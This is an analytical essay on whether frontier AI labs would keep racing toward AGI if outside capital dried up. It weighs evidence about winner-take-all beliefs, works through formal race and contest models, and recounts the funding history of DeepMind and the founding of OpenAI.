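# Would AI Labs Keep Racing Without Abundant Capital? The Role of Winner-Take-All Beliefs About AGI

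## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Some definitions are stricter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires a system to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are trying to build AGI. They are known as frontier labs because they train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Many of their founders and many officials have said that whoever reaches AGI first will gain a lasting and perhaps decisive advantage.

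The attempt is expensive, mostly because of compute, the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. A single training run, in which a model learns from data, can occupy thousands of chips for months. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Revenue from customers covers only part of the company's costs. In December 2026, *OpenAI går back 45 miljarder dollar*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS relaying The Information, reported that OpenAI would burn about $45 billion in cash that year, up from $8 billion the year before.

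Investors fill that gap. If they and the lenders withdrew, OpenAI would need savings or new revenue nearly as large as its whole compute budget, leaving reserves aside. Would it and its rivals keep racing about as hard? A Wall Street Journal column carried by Mint in September 2026 warned that the boom could reverse quickly if a leading AI start-up faced a funding gap. CzechCrunch's *OpenAI zažilo nečekanou věc* reported that by the end of October, technology shares had fallen and OpenAI was struggling to fill a funding round.

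### Where the money comes from

AI developers can fund themselves with equity, debt, their own earnings or state money. Equity investors receive a share of the company but no promise of repayment, so what they pay depends on what they hope the company will become. Venture capital funds put $150 billion into big AI start-ups in 2025, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s cash burn will be one of the big bubble questions* (2026). Lenders expect repayment on a schedule, whether they buy bonds, lease out equipment or make loans. A growing part of this lending is private credit, which comes from investment funds instead of banks. Outstanding private credit to AI-related companies has grown from near zero to over $200 billion, according to *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks.

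A profitable company can fund investment from its operating cash flow, which is the cash its business brings in before capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres). Free cash flow is what remains after that spending. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle historically paid for much of their investment out of operating cash flow and carried little debt. Aldasoro and colleagues found that these companies' building plans have grown so large that they are now borrowing as well. Governments can also pay, through grants, contracts or programmes of their own. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

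Equity and debt together make up outside finance, and the question here is what happens when it becomes scarce. This is hard to observe for two reasons. First, a lab that keeps spending for some months after its investors lose interest may only be spending money from its last round. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, which would last well over two years at $45 billion a year if the investors had paid all of it in. Second, the four sources overlap. According to the column in Mint, Oracle borrows to build data centres and counts on OpenAI for hundreds of billions of dollars of future revenue, while OpenAI in turn counts on backers such as Nvidia and SoftBank. Some of what looks like a cloud company's own earnings is therefore investors' money that has passed through a start-up.

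### The belief and the race

The winner-take-all belief is that the first to build AGI will gain most of the benefit or power, and later arrivals will gain little. The usual argument for it relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then help build the next. If this is possible, a developer's lead of a few months might widen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the end point a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else.

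*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists four things someone has to assume for racing to make sense on winner-take-all grounds: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it while competitors do not gives a decisive strategic advantage, that it matters a great deal who holds that advantage, and that somebody else is racing or will. The paper is about states, but the list applies to companies with little change. The motive could easily lapse, because a founder who came to think AGI was forty years off, or that rivals would catch up within a year of any breakthrough, would lose most of the reason to hurry.

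Racing here means spending more, or moving faster and with less caution, because a rival might reach the goal first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define it more narrowly, as conduct driven primarily by the goal of reaching AGI before others. They add that a race needs a finish line, so countries competing over GDP are not racing, since no level of GDP ends the contest. Both definitions include a motive, so a large budget alone does not show that anyone is racing.

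To explain how companies behave, we need to know whether their leaders hold the winner-take-all belief, even if it is false. Trout (2025) makes this point about the AI industry in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and concludes that the industry's leaders do appear to believe that winning amounts to deciding humanity's fate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would bring complete domination, and in 2025 they did not think a race to AGI was yet under way.

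### Three claims

People who say that the belief "drives" the race may mean any of these:

1. The belief started the race.
2. The belief would keep some race going without abundant capital.
3. The belief would keep the race going at about its present intensity without abundant capital.

The claim about origins is historical. Records from a lab's founding would support it if they showed that the founders acted out of fear that someone else would reach AGI first, particularly if they had no product or revenue in view. Records showing mainly a commercial plan would weaken it, as would evidence that most contenders entered only after a rival had demonstrated a profitable product. Even a clear answer would settle little about why labs race today, because a company's reasons can change after its founding, and one that owes returns to thousands of shareholders has acquired other reasons to continue.

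Showing that some race would survive without abundant capital is perhaps too low a bar, since Google and Meta could keep competing out of their own earnings. It is harder to show that winner-take-all beliefs would keep labs racing. Evidence for this would be a developer that lost its funding and then protected frontier training while it cut everything else, or founders who put in their own fortunes or accepted terrible terms to stay in. If labs that ran short of money instead gave up frontier training and relied on their existing products, the claim would look weak, at least for the start-ups.

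The claim that labs would race with similar intensity is the demanding one, and it matters most to anyone who hopes a market crash would slow AI development. It would be confirmed if outside finance fell sharply and reserves ran down, yet developers still moved as fast and as incautiously as before. If training shrank roughly in line with the money, the claim would be false. Steady training through a mild funding squeeze would not prove it true, because money may not have been the binding constraint, meaning the limit that sets the outcome. A lab that cannot get enough chips or electricity will train the same models whether it has $20 billion in the bank or $40 billion.

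"About as hard" is also ambiguous, because it could describe the share of their resources that labs devote to racing or how fast they progress. If two labs lost half their budgets but spent every remaining dollar on beating each other, that share would not fall, but progress would still be slower. The absolute pace and the degree of caution seem to be better measures for the risks that people worry about. The pace also has to be judged against rapid growth in spending. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* (2026). If they held spending flat for a year, Anthropic would end up at a quarter of the level it had been heading for, and OpenAI at a third.

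### Measuring intensity

Total spending is an imperfect measure of racing because it includes the ordinary costs of running a business. Using press reports of Anthropic's own projections, Epoch AI estimates that the company's 2025 expenses were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models, against revenue of $4.5 billion. The other $5.6 billion, which included staff and the computing used to serve customers, exceeded revenue, so Anthropic would have lost money even without training any models. A rise in spending may therefore reflect more customers rather than more racing.

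Training scale, the amount of computation that goes into a new model, is a more direct measure of racing, but it doesn't necessarily change with a lab's budget either. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for only a small share of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went largely to experiments, which leave chips idle more often and so get less computation per dollar. A lab short of cash could therefore cut experiments, keep its largest training run, and appear unaffected for a while.

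Time between releases is easier to observe from outside. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) estimates the number of months between advances on 24 standard tests for eight frontier labs. It excludes leaderboards that fill up with minor variants of the same model, which would make the labs look faster than they are. It also excludes tests on which the labs have already reached the maximum score, because further advances hardly register there and the gaps would look too long. These estimates are based on when companies publish, which may differ from when they finish. A few days after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on a widely used index. Some commentators suspect that American labs hold trained models in reserve for such moments. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds the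 sequence consistent with that suspicion but notes that no public evidence confirms it.

One measure of a lab's caution is how long it tests a model before release. GPT-4 underwent six months of safety testing, while testers of OpenAI's later model o3 had only days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which relays a Financial Times report of April 2025. The report's sources said the reason was to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. This evidence is limited to two models and the accounts of people involved in the testing, but it is about as direct a sign of racing as outsiders get. Testing takes time and staff, so a lab that is running out of cash has an extra reason to skimp on it. A funding shortage could therefore shorten testing further and make the race more reckless, even as spending fell.

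The number of contenders depends on whether one counts by compute or by capability. Epoch AI names five labs as the frontier in compute in late 2025, whereas *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* counts eight that had been at or near the frontier in capability since 2023. Moonshot shows that a lab can have a capable model but too little compute. Its model was good enough to provoke quick responses, yet within days of the release it had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Scarce capital would probably leave fewer contenders, but one can't tell from their number whether those remaining would ease off or race harder.

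### Other reasons to race

Profit is the most serious rival explanation. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models the boom as a contest among firms for a few dominant positions in a market where the winners take most of the revenue. The model doesn't require AGI or any belief about world domination, yet it yields investment about 1.5 times the efficient level, and around three times where demand responds less to price. Extravagant spending is therefore what one would expect even from companies seeking only a very large profit. The two explanations predict different behavior if returns disappoint. Fortune (2026) reports a warning in the BIS's annual report that disappointing returns could set off a sudden pullback in financing and a long investment bust. At that point, a profit-seeker should retreat, while a founder who thinks the first AGI decides everything should keep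 investing as long as any money remains.

Trout describes how the profit motive is stronger for start-ups, because a young company that stops growing as fast as it promised loses its backers and then probably its independence. That pressure depends on having investors.

Companies with an established business may race to defend it. If people start asking a chatbot instead of using a search engine, the search engine's owner has to respond, whatever it thinks of AGI. This motive would also keep the race going without outside finance, so continued spending by Google in a downturn would be weak evidence that winner-take-all beliefs drive the race.

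Scientific ambition is harder to identify. Some researchers want to build AGI for its own sake, or think its benefits in medicine and elsewhere are so large that it should come as early as possible. They would have a reason to hurry even without rivals. They would probably persist on small budgets, but would be unlikely to cut testing short in response to a competitor's announcement. The desire for status does involve rivals, since the credit for a discovery goes mostly to whoever makes it first. This motive closely resembles the winner-take-all belief, and the two may be impossible to separate in a founder who has both. Trout adds that founders of technology start-ups tend to be overconfident and fond of risk, which would make any of these motives look stronger from outside.

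### Which evidence deserves most weight

Almost everyone who has spoken publicly about the race had something to gain by it. A chief executive who tells investors that AGI is near and that the winner takes everything is also giving them a reason to invest, since the winner would be the most valuable company in history. Labs can use the same argument with governments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum record that OpenAI has opposed certain regulations, for example on copyrighted material, by saying that they would harm America's chances against China. The international relations paper *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* starts from the premise that a person with a motive to mislead cannot make her private information credible just by stating it. This section therefore ranks public statements as the weakest evidence. Trout's conclusion that AI leaders sincerely believe in the stakes rests largely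 on such statements. It may well be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the wording suggests.

Private statements from before the speaker sought money are better evidence. A founder who writes to a colleague about the danger of a rival's success, without copying in investors, has less reason to exaggerate. The founder may still have some reason to, because such letters often aim to recruit someone, and a potential donor creates much the same incentive as an investor.

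Choices that require a sacrifice deserve the most weight as evidence of belief. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals in AI into four types. A company can make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, incur costs at the outset that it cannot recover, take on costs that fall due in later instalments, or pay up front for something that may earn the money back. The scheme covers messages meant for others to read, but any decision can be judged by what the person gave up. A data centre built with other people's money is therefore weaker evidence of its founder's convictions than its price suggests. Turning down a lucrative offer, or holding back a finished model while a rival releases one, is stronger evidence.

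A costly choice shows that a lab had some strong motive, but identifying the motive requires the lab's private records. SpaceX, which owns one of the five labs Epoch AI classes as frontier, has begun renting out some of its data-centre capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. A company convinced that second place is worth nothing would hesitate to supply its competitors with compute. The simplest explanation is that SpaceX wants the rent, though a company that thought it could no longer win might do the same.

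## The idea that the first to build AGI takes everything, and models of such a race

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described how machines might surpass human intelligence. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens by declaring that human survival depends on building an "ultraintelligent" machine early, meaning one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, Good expected these machines to design even better ones, a process now called recursive self-improvement. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", and Gizmodo notes that discussions of AI rarely omit this argument.

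Good compared machines with people, and his argument doesn't involve rivalry between builders. Rivalry matters in Bostrom's concept of a decisive strategic advantage. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote it, the advantage has to be enough for complete world domination. A company that took most of the world's AI revenue for twenty years would win an enormous prize but come nowhere near that. Several founders of AI labs held some version of the belief that the first to build AGI takes everything, but it often isn't clear whether they meant dominating the world or just a market.

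Whoever starts an intelligence explosion would take everything only if AI improved itself quickly, the leader's head start lasted long enough to be useful, and nobody could copy the leading system in the meantime.

### Would a short lead be enough?

Many researchers find rapid self-improvement plausible. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts in which more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the first stages of self-improvement may already be visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI developers. They also report sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

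If AI research had already begun to compound inside one lab, that lab should be pulling ahead of the others. There is little sign of this, and Anthropic's quick response to Kimi K3 suggests that rivals remain close. The gaps may be larger than they look if some labs are holding back finished models. Every lab may also be speeding up at once, since they all have coding agents.

Near-ties between labs today might not matter much if progress became steep enough. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which AI goes from automating software engineering for machine learning to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months. On Gan's capability index, the first half of that climb takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A lab that trailed by three months in everything, including compute, would therefore be only about halfway up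 when the leader finished. These figures are hypothetical, but they show how someone could see several labs nearly tied and still believe that the first to build AGI will take everything.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be decisive. They imagine numbering the levels of AI capability. Winner-take-all reasoning seems to assume a level at which the leader can dominate a rival just one level below. Dominance may instead require a much wider gap, such as level 30 against level 15. Military strength also depends on having many weapons, and robotics has advanced too slowly for a clever AI to manufacture them quickly. And if extra compute and data bring diminishing returns, pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it.

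Followers can also copy a rival's model, either by distillation, which means training their own model on its answers, or by theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of cybersecurity on which only the top level would keep out a determined, well-resourced state. AI companies are at about level two or three, and a few months of hurried work would not get them to four or five. A thief would still need the skill to run and improve the stolen model.

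Copying is a stronger reason to doubt that one country could dominate another than that one company could beat another, because a rival start-up can't count on having a spy agency. Companies can use distillation, but it requires access to the leading model, and a lab that expected an intelligence explosion could stop selling that access. So the evidence for a lasting lead is thin, and the evidence against it comes mostly from a period in which labs sell their models to anyone who pays.

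### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that the first AI will be transformative and models how a race to build it affects caution. Each of several competing teams receives a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI avoids disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

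Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". A team with zero enmity doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team that held the winner-take-all belief would expect losers to get nothing, so its enmity would be close to 1.

Armstrong and colleagues solve for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With n teams, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or complete safety if that value is 1 or more. Skimping on safety improves a team's chance of winning but makes its AI riskier in the cases where it would have won anyway. With many teams those cases are rare, so each team has less to lose by being reckless.

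Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and more teams usually do too. Surprisingly, so does knowing other teams' capability. When every team can see the others' capability, the leader takes only as much risk as it needs to stay ahead of the runner-up, so its safety level equals the gap between them divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.1, the leader's AI fails 90% of the time. A close race in which teams can see each other's capability is about the worst case in the model, and it is roughly the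 situation AI developers are in now.

However, extra teams can make disaster slightly less likely in one case, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. At µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

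Skimping on safety costs nothing in this model, so a shortage of money would not change the temptation to skimp. It could reduce the danger only by driving teams out of the race. That effect might be large, since going from five teams to two halves the risk when enmity is 1 and teams know their own capability.

The expected date of the prize matters too. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race as a series of steps, each of which brings a small benefit, with a large prize at the end. Developers who skip safety work move faster but risk losing their winnings to a setback. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy yields the most. In the main example, skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and the prize is worth 2,500 times the benefit from one step.

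If the prize is only about a hundred steps away, reckless developers take over unless the probability of a setback exceeds about 78%. When that probability is between 33% and 78%, recklessness spreads even though all developers would do better if everyone were careful. If the prize is so distant that the benefits along the way outweigh it, careful developers can prevail. So a lab has to believe the prize is near, as well as huge, to become reckless.

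### A contest with limited money

Neither of those models includes a budget. The simplest way to add one is a contest between two labs for a prize worth V, in which each lab's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. Each unit of spending costs c, which goes up when investors or lenders demand a higher return. If one lab spends x and the other spends y, the first expects to gain:

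V × x/(x + y) − c × x

Each lab should keep spending until one more unit adds only as much to its expected winnings as it costs. That happens when V × y/(x + y)² = c. The labs are identical, so x = y, and each spends V/(4c). With V = 4,000 and c = 1, each spends 1,000.

Now suppose money becomes 25% more expensive, so that c = 1.25. Each lab spends 800, a fifth less than before, though it still pays 1,000 once financing is included. A strong enough belief in the value of the prize can offset the higher cost of money. If both labs decided that the prize was worth 5,000, they would go back to spending 1,000.

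It can't make up for money that nobody will provide. Suppose c is 1 again and investors refuse to give one lab more than 250 on any terms. The other lab's best reply is √(V × y/c) − y, which is √(4,000 × 250) − 250, or 750. This second lab can raise all the money it wants, but it spends a quarter less than before because a weak rival is cheaper to beat, and it now wins 75% of the time.

If investors cap each lab's spending at 250, both spend 250, though each would like to spend 750. Doubling V to 8,000 raises the amount each would like to spend to about 1,160, but each still spends 250. Spending would also stay at 250 if V fell to 1,000. An outsider who saw only the spending could not tell whether the labs thought they were competing for the future of the world or for a decent business.

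Belief in a winner-take-all race therefore determines how much labs spend only when they aren't limited by how much money they can get. Whether they would race about as hard without abundant capital depends partly on how capital becomes scarce. If it becomes more expensive, labs slow down somewhat, though strong belief can offset this. If it is rationed, belief no longer affects how much they spend, although it may still affect what they cut first.

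In the same example, three identical labs with no caps each spend about 889, for a total of 2,667. If one drops out, the other two raise their spending to 1,000 each, but the industry's total falls to 2,000.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The two labs value the prize equally, the loser gets nothing, and both care only about expected profit. They choose their spending once, at the same time, knowing each other's limits. Neither has a head start or any trouble buying chips. The least realistic assumption seems to be that the cap is independent of V. Investors fund AI labs partly because they also believe in the prize, so a rise in V would probably raise the cap. The difficult case for a lab is when its investors stop believing in the prize but its founders still do.

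### Deploying before it makes sense

Economists who study "real options" treat an investment as a right that a company can use now or later. If the outcome is uncertain and the money can't be recovered, waiting is valuable, so the standard advice is to delay. Waiting is less valuable when a rival may move first. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025, Tan (2026) asks what happens if a failure would also ruin everyone.

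Tan has two players who could each deploy AGI. The first to do so pays an investment cost, I. With probability π the AGI is safe and the leader gets its value, V. Otherwise both players suffer a loss, D. The probability of safety rises with the time spent on safety research. In the strict winner-take-all case, where the follower gets none of the value, the payoffs are:

Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

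Follower: −(1 − π)D

A player deploys as soon as leading is better than following. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same either way, so it drops out of the comparison, and the player deploys once V reaches I/π, however severe the catastrophe would be. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose I = 100, π = 0.5 and D = 1,000. Each player is ready to deploy once AGI is worth 200. But a player who counted the possible catastrophe would need it to be worth 1,200 before deployment had a positive expected value. Tan calls the range between 200 and 1,200 the "suicide region". If D doubles, the upper limit rises to 2,200 and the lower one stays at 200.

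Investment cost works differently, because only the leader pays it. If this cost, I, doubles to 200, the players wait until AGI is worth 400. Expensive capital therefore holds back a player even when the prospect of ruin does not. Tan uses the same asymmetry in proposing that developers post a large deposit and forfeit it if they deploy without safety certification. But the cost has this effect only if the lab has yet to pay it. A lab that has already trained its AGI has spent most of the money, so a funding crisis at that point might do little to stop it from deploying.

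Tan also considers players who think they are safer than their rivals. Such players deploy sooner the more they fear catastrophe. With D at 1,000 and I at 100, a player that estimates its own chance of safe deployment at 50% and its rival's at 40% would deploy at any positive value of V.

The main weakness is that Tan offers little evidence for the winner-take-all assumption, on which the result depends heavily. If the follower got a quarter of the value, the threshold for deployment would double, and if it got half, neither player would rush at all. The cancellation also requires that the rival will deploy if you don't, at the same risk. If your waiting might lead the rival to wait too, it could prevent the catastrophe, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan acknowledges a 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from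 misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that they model the choice before a race starts, whereas his players are already in one.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Gan's paper of November 2026 tries to quantify the contest's contribution. In its model, three labs go through the 18-month climb described above. Each divides its compute between serving customers, capability research and safety research, with the safety share fixed at 5%. A lab that does more capability research arrives earlier but adds to the danger. Since a catastrophe at any lab destroys all three businesses, each lab bears only part of the risk that its own speed creates.

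A lab that arrives earlier is also more likely to win a commercial prize, which makes up half of the industry's final value. This contest is far from winner-take-all. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are tied.

Gan compares three situations:

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the climb | Chance of catastrophe |
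|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize goes to a lab at random | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's model, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. If each lab is first made to bear the full danger of its own research, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two figures is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

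These are shares of risk, and the shares of speed differ. Removing the contest first adds 37 of the 51 months that separate the race from the common rule, or about 72%. Removing it second adds about 63% of that gap, using Gan's formula for arrival dates. In either order, the contest is the largest single reason for speed in the baseline scenario.

But the method almost guarantees a large share. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing labs put half their compute into research. He then adjusts the strength of the contest until the labs in the model choose that split. A racing lab in the model accepts another month of delay only if it cuts cumulative danger by 8.3 percentage points. Impatience and the danger that falls on others explain 0.75 of those points, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest. The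 model leaves out scientific ambition, pressure from investors and revenue along the way, so their effects would also be attributed to the contest. Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and the 65% should not be read as an estimate of what drives OpenAI or Google.

The model is more useful for showing how sensitive a race might be to belief. If a head start mattered half as much, labs would put 8% of their compute into research and take 29 months. If it mattered twice as much, they would put in 95% and take under 15. The number of labs has a similar effect, with two labs taking about 28 months and four taking under 15. Gan also concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, would leave the race as fast as before.

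In this model, compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so capital never runs short. Gan's equations can still give a rough idea of what scarcity would do, because capability depends on how much compute goes into research, whether a lab changes its total compute or the share it spends on research. Halving every lab's compute would lengthen the climb from 18 months to about 22. If compute stopped growing at the start of the climb, the climb would take about 32 months with half of each lab's compute going to research, or about 23 months with 95%.

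### Does the winner gain anything?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is bad even for the actor most likely to win. For most of the argument they accept that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, but they object that a hurried winner may lose control of its AGI and be unable to use that advantage. A developer moving twice as fast has half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Safety tests are also of little value to a developer that won't stop when its AI fails them.

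Keeping an AGI under its makers' control would not by itself prevent other dangers. A country that expects a rival's AGI to dominate it has a reason to attack first. AI that could locate nuclear submarines would weaken the threat of retaliation that deters nuclear war. Competition might also lead people to hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until nobody is in charge, even if each system follows its instructions.

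The best reply is that a determined rival will create most of these dangers anyway, so staying out would give up the prize for very little added safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own numbers are consistent with this reply. They score mutual restraint at 3 for each side, racing alone at 4 and being left behind at 0, and they lower the score for mutual racing from 2 to 1 to reflect the dangers. Racing is still the better choice whether the other side holds back (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0).

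They admit they are unsure whether one should race against an opponent who is certain to race. Their case assumes that agreements or deterrence can influence the opponent's choice, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. They also mention that catastrophe might be worse than losing, which would push the score for mutual racing below 0 and make it sensible to hold back even if the opponent is certain to race. They set that possibility aside, although it seems like the most important one for anyone who takes human extinction seriously.

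The two recent formal papers differ on how much one lab's restraint would achieve. In Tan's model, only the first deployment can cause a catastrophe, and it is equally dangerous whoever makes it, so a player who holds back protects nobody. In Gan's model, every lab's research adds to the danger. If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the others ease off from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Everyone would benefit, but by Gan's formula, the lab that slowed would see its own chance of the prize drop from one in three to about one in eighty.

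## DeepMind, Google and the founding of OpenAI, 2010–2016

All of those models begin with at least two developers who want to be first, but DeepMind had hardly any competition when Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010. In *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson describes a talk Hassabis gave beside San Francisco Bay that August. Hassabis faltered before he could say "AGI", apparently startled to be stating his ambition in public.

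Hassabis said that ambition was to "get a shitload of computers and solve intelligence." Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about DeepMind, told Persuasion that Hassabis and Legg had met at a lecture on AI safety. Mallaby thinks people started the early labs, including DeepMind, partly to make the technology safe.

Someone who wanted to solve intelligence, or to make it safe, could have started DeepMind even if nobody else was trying. Its founding is therefore poor evidence that winner-take-all beliefs started the race. OpenAI's founding five years later is a much better test.

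### DeepMind's investors

DeepMind raised little money by later standards. *Two great recent startup stories* (2025), a blog post that reconstructs the company's ownership from British filings, records one round of £2 million and suggests that DeepMind had no revenue before Google bought it. In 2014 Business Insider reported an estimate that the company had raised $50 million in total.

The founders gave up most of their ownership to raise that money. Hassabis started with about 80% of the shares. By the time of the sale he held 21%, according to company records in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. Founders Fund, the venture capital firm of PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, held 27%. If Google paid $600 million and every share counted equally, that stake was worth about $164 million. The prospect of profit is enough to explain the investment, although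 a fund that cared only about profit could have found safer investments than a company with no product.

Other backers seem to have had mixed reasons. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has since given heavily to AI safety research, ended up with about 1% of DeepMind. In the comments under *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he clarifies that his fund joined only in the second and third rounds.

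Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, met Hassabis at a conference in 2012. According to the TIME article *The control key* (2023), Musk explained over lunch at his rocket factory that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid destroyed civilization. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Musk later bought a small stake in DeepMind, which gave him some information about the company's progress but no control over it. He has said he wanted to keep an eye on the technology.

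### The sale to Google

In January 2014, some of DeepMind's venture capital backers went back on promises of further funding, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Demis Hassabis Ignored Elon Musk and Sold DeepMind to Google* (2026), which isn't a strong source for events twelve years earlier. DeepMind was probably not about to close, since Business Insider reported that it had $23 million in cash. That would have paid a team of researchers for a while but would not have bought the computers Hassabis wanted. Venture funds also usually need to sell their stakes within a few years, which is awkward for a project that might take decades.

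Facebook was in serious talks to buy DeepMind late in 2013, but Google won the deal with help from Larry Page, its co-founder and then chief executive. Reported prices range from $400 million to $650 million, perhaps ten times what investors had put in. Google had already been competing with DeepMind for researchers, and the purchase ended that competition.

Musk warned Hassabis against the sale, without success. As part of the deal, Google promised an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology, but never disclosed its members. The founders seem to have thought the promise was not enough. Ten people familiar with Hassabis's time at Google told Reuters (2025) that he and his co-founders tried to shield DeepMind from corporate interference, and that he worked for several years to spin it off or at least win it the right to operate independently. DeepMind is still part of Alphabet,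 Google's parent.

This was a small early case of an AGI lab whose investors held back. DeepMind could have dropped AGI and built something it could sell. Instead it looked for a richer owner and gave up its independence, which its founders then spent years trying to recover. Their commitment to AGI evidently survived the shortage of venture capital, but Google was funding them by then, so the episode can't show what they would have done if nobody had been willing to pay.

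### Altman's proposal

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran Y Combinator (YC), a company that funds and advises young start-ups, emailed Musk. He wrote that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was almost certainly no. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from the court file of *Musk v. Altman*, the two men's later lawsuit over the company they founded.

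Sam Altman proposed to Elon Musk that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI." He hoped to recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers and give them start-up-style compensation if the project succeeded. A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the project would comply with and support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation."

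Even if Altman was right that nobody can stop AI, it doesn't follow that another lab improves matters. The newcomer has to be a better winner than Google, and its arrival must not make the race so much faster or more careless that the benefit disappears. The second condition seems hard to meet, since in Armstrong and colleagues' model an extra team usually raises the chance of disaster. Altman's email includes no discussion of this condition or of trying to influence Google from inside, though Musk might reasonably have replied to the latter that he had already been a DeepMind shareholder and failed to stop the sale.

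A month later Altman set out the plan in more detail. The lab's mission would be to create "the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals. It would start with seven to ten people. Five other people would oversee it, and Altman suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Those five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious. Altman said safety should be a first-class requirement. He also wanted to hold back a public letter about regulating AI until the lab was under way. Musk replied that he agreed with all of it.

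The plan makes most sense if Altman and Musk thought the first general AI would give its owner unusual power. Five people would need to decide what is good for the world only if they expected to control its future. The plan doesn't mention revenue, and the thinking it suggests is much closer to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage than to a belief that the first company would dominate a market.

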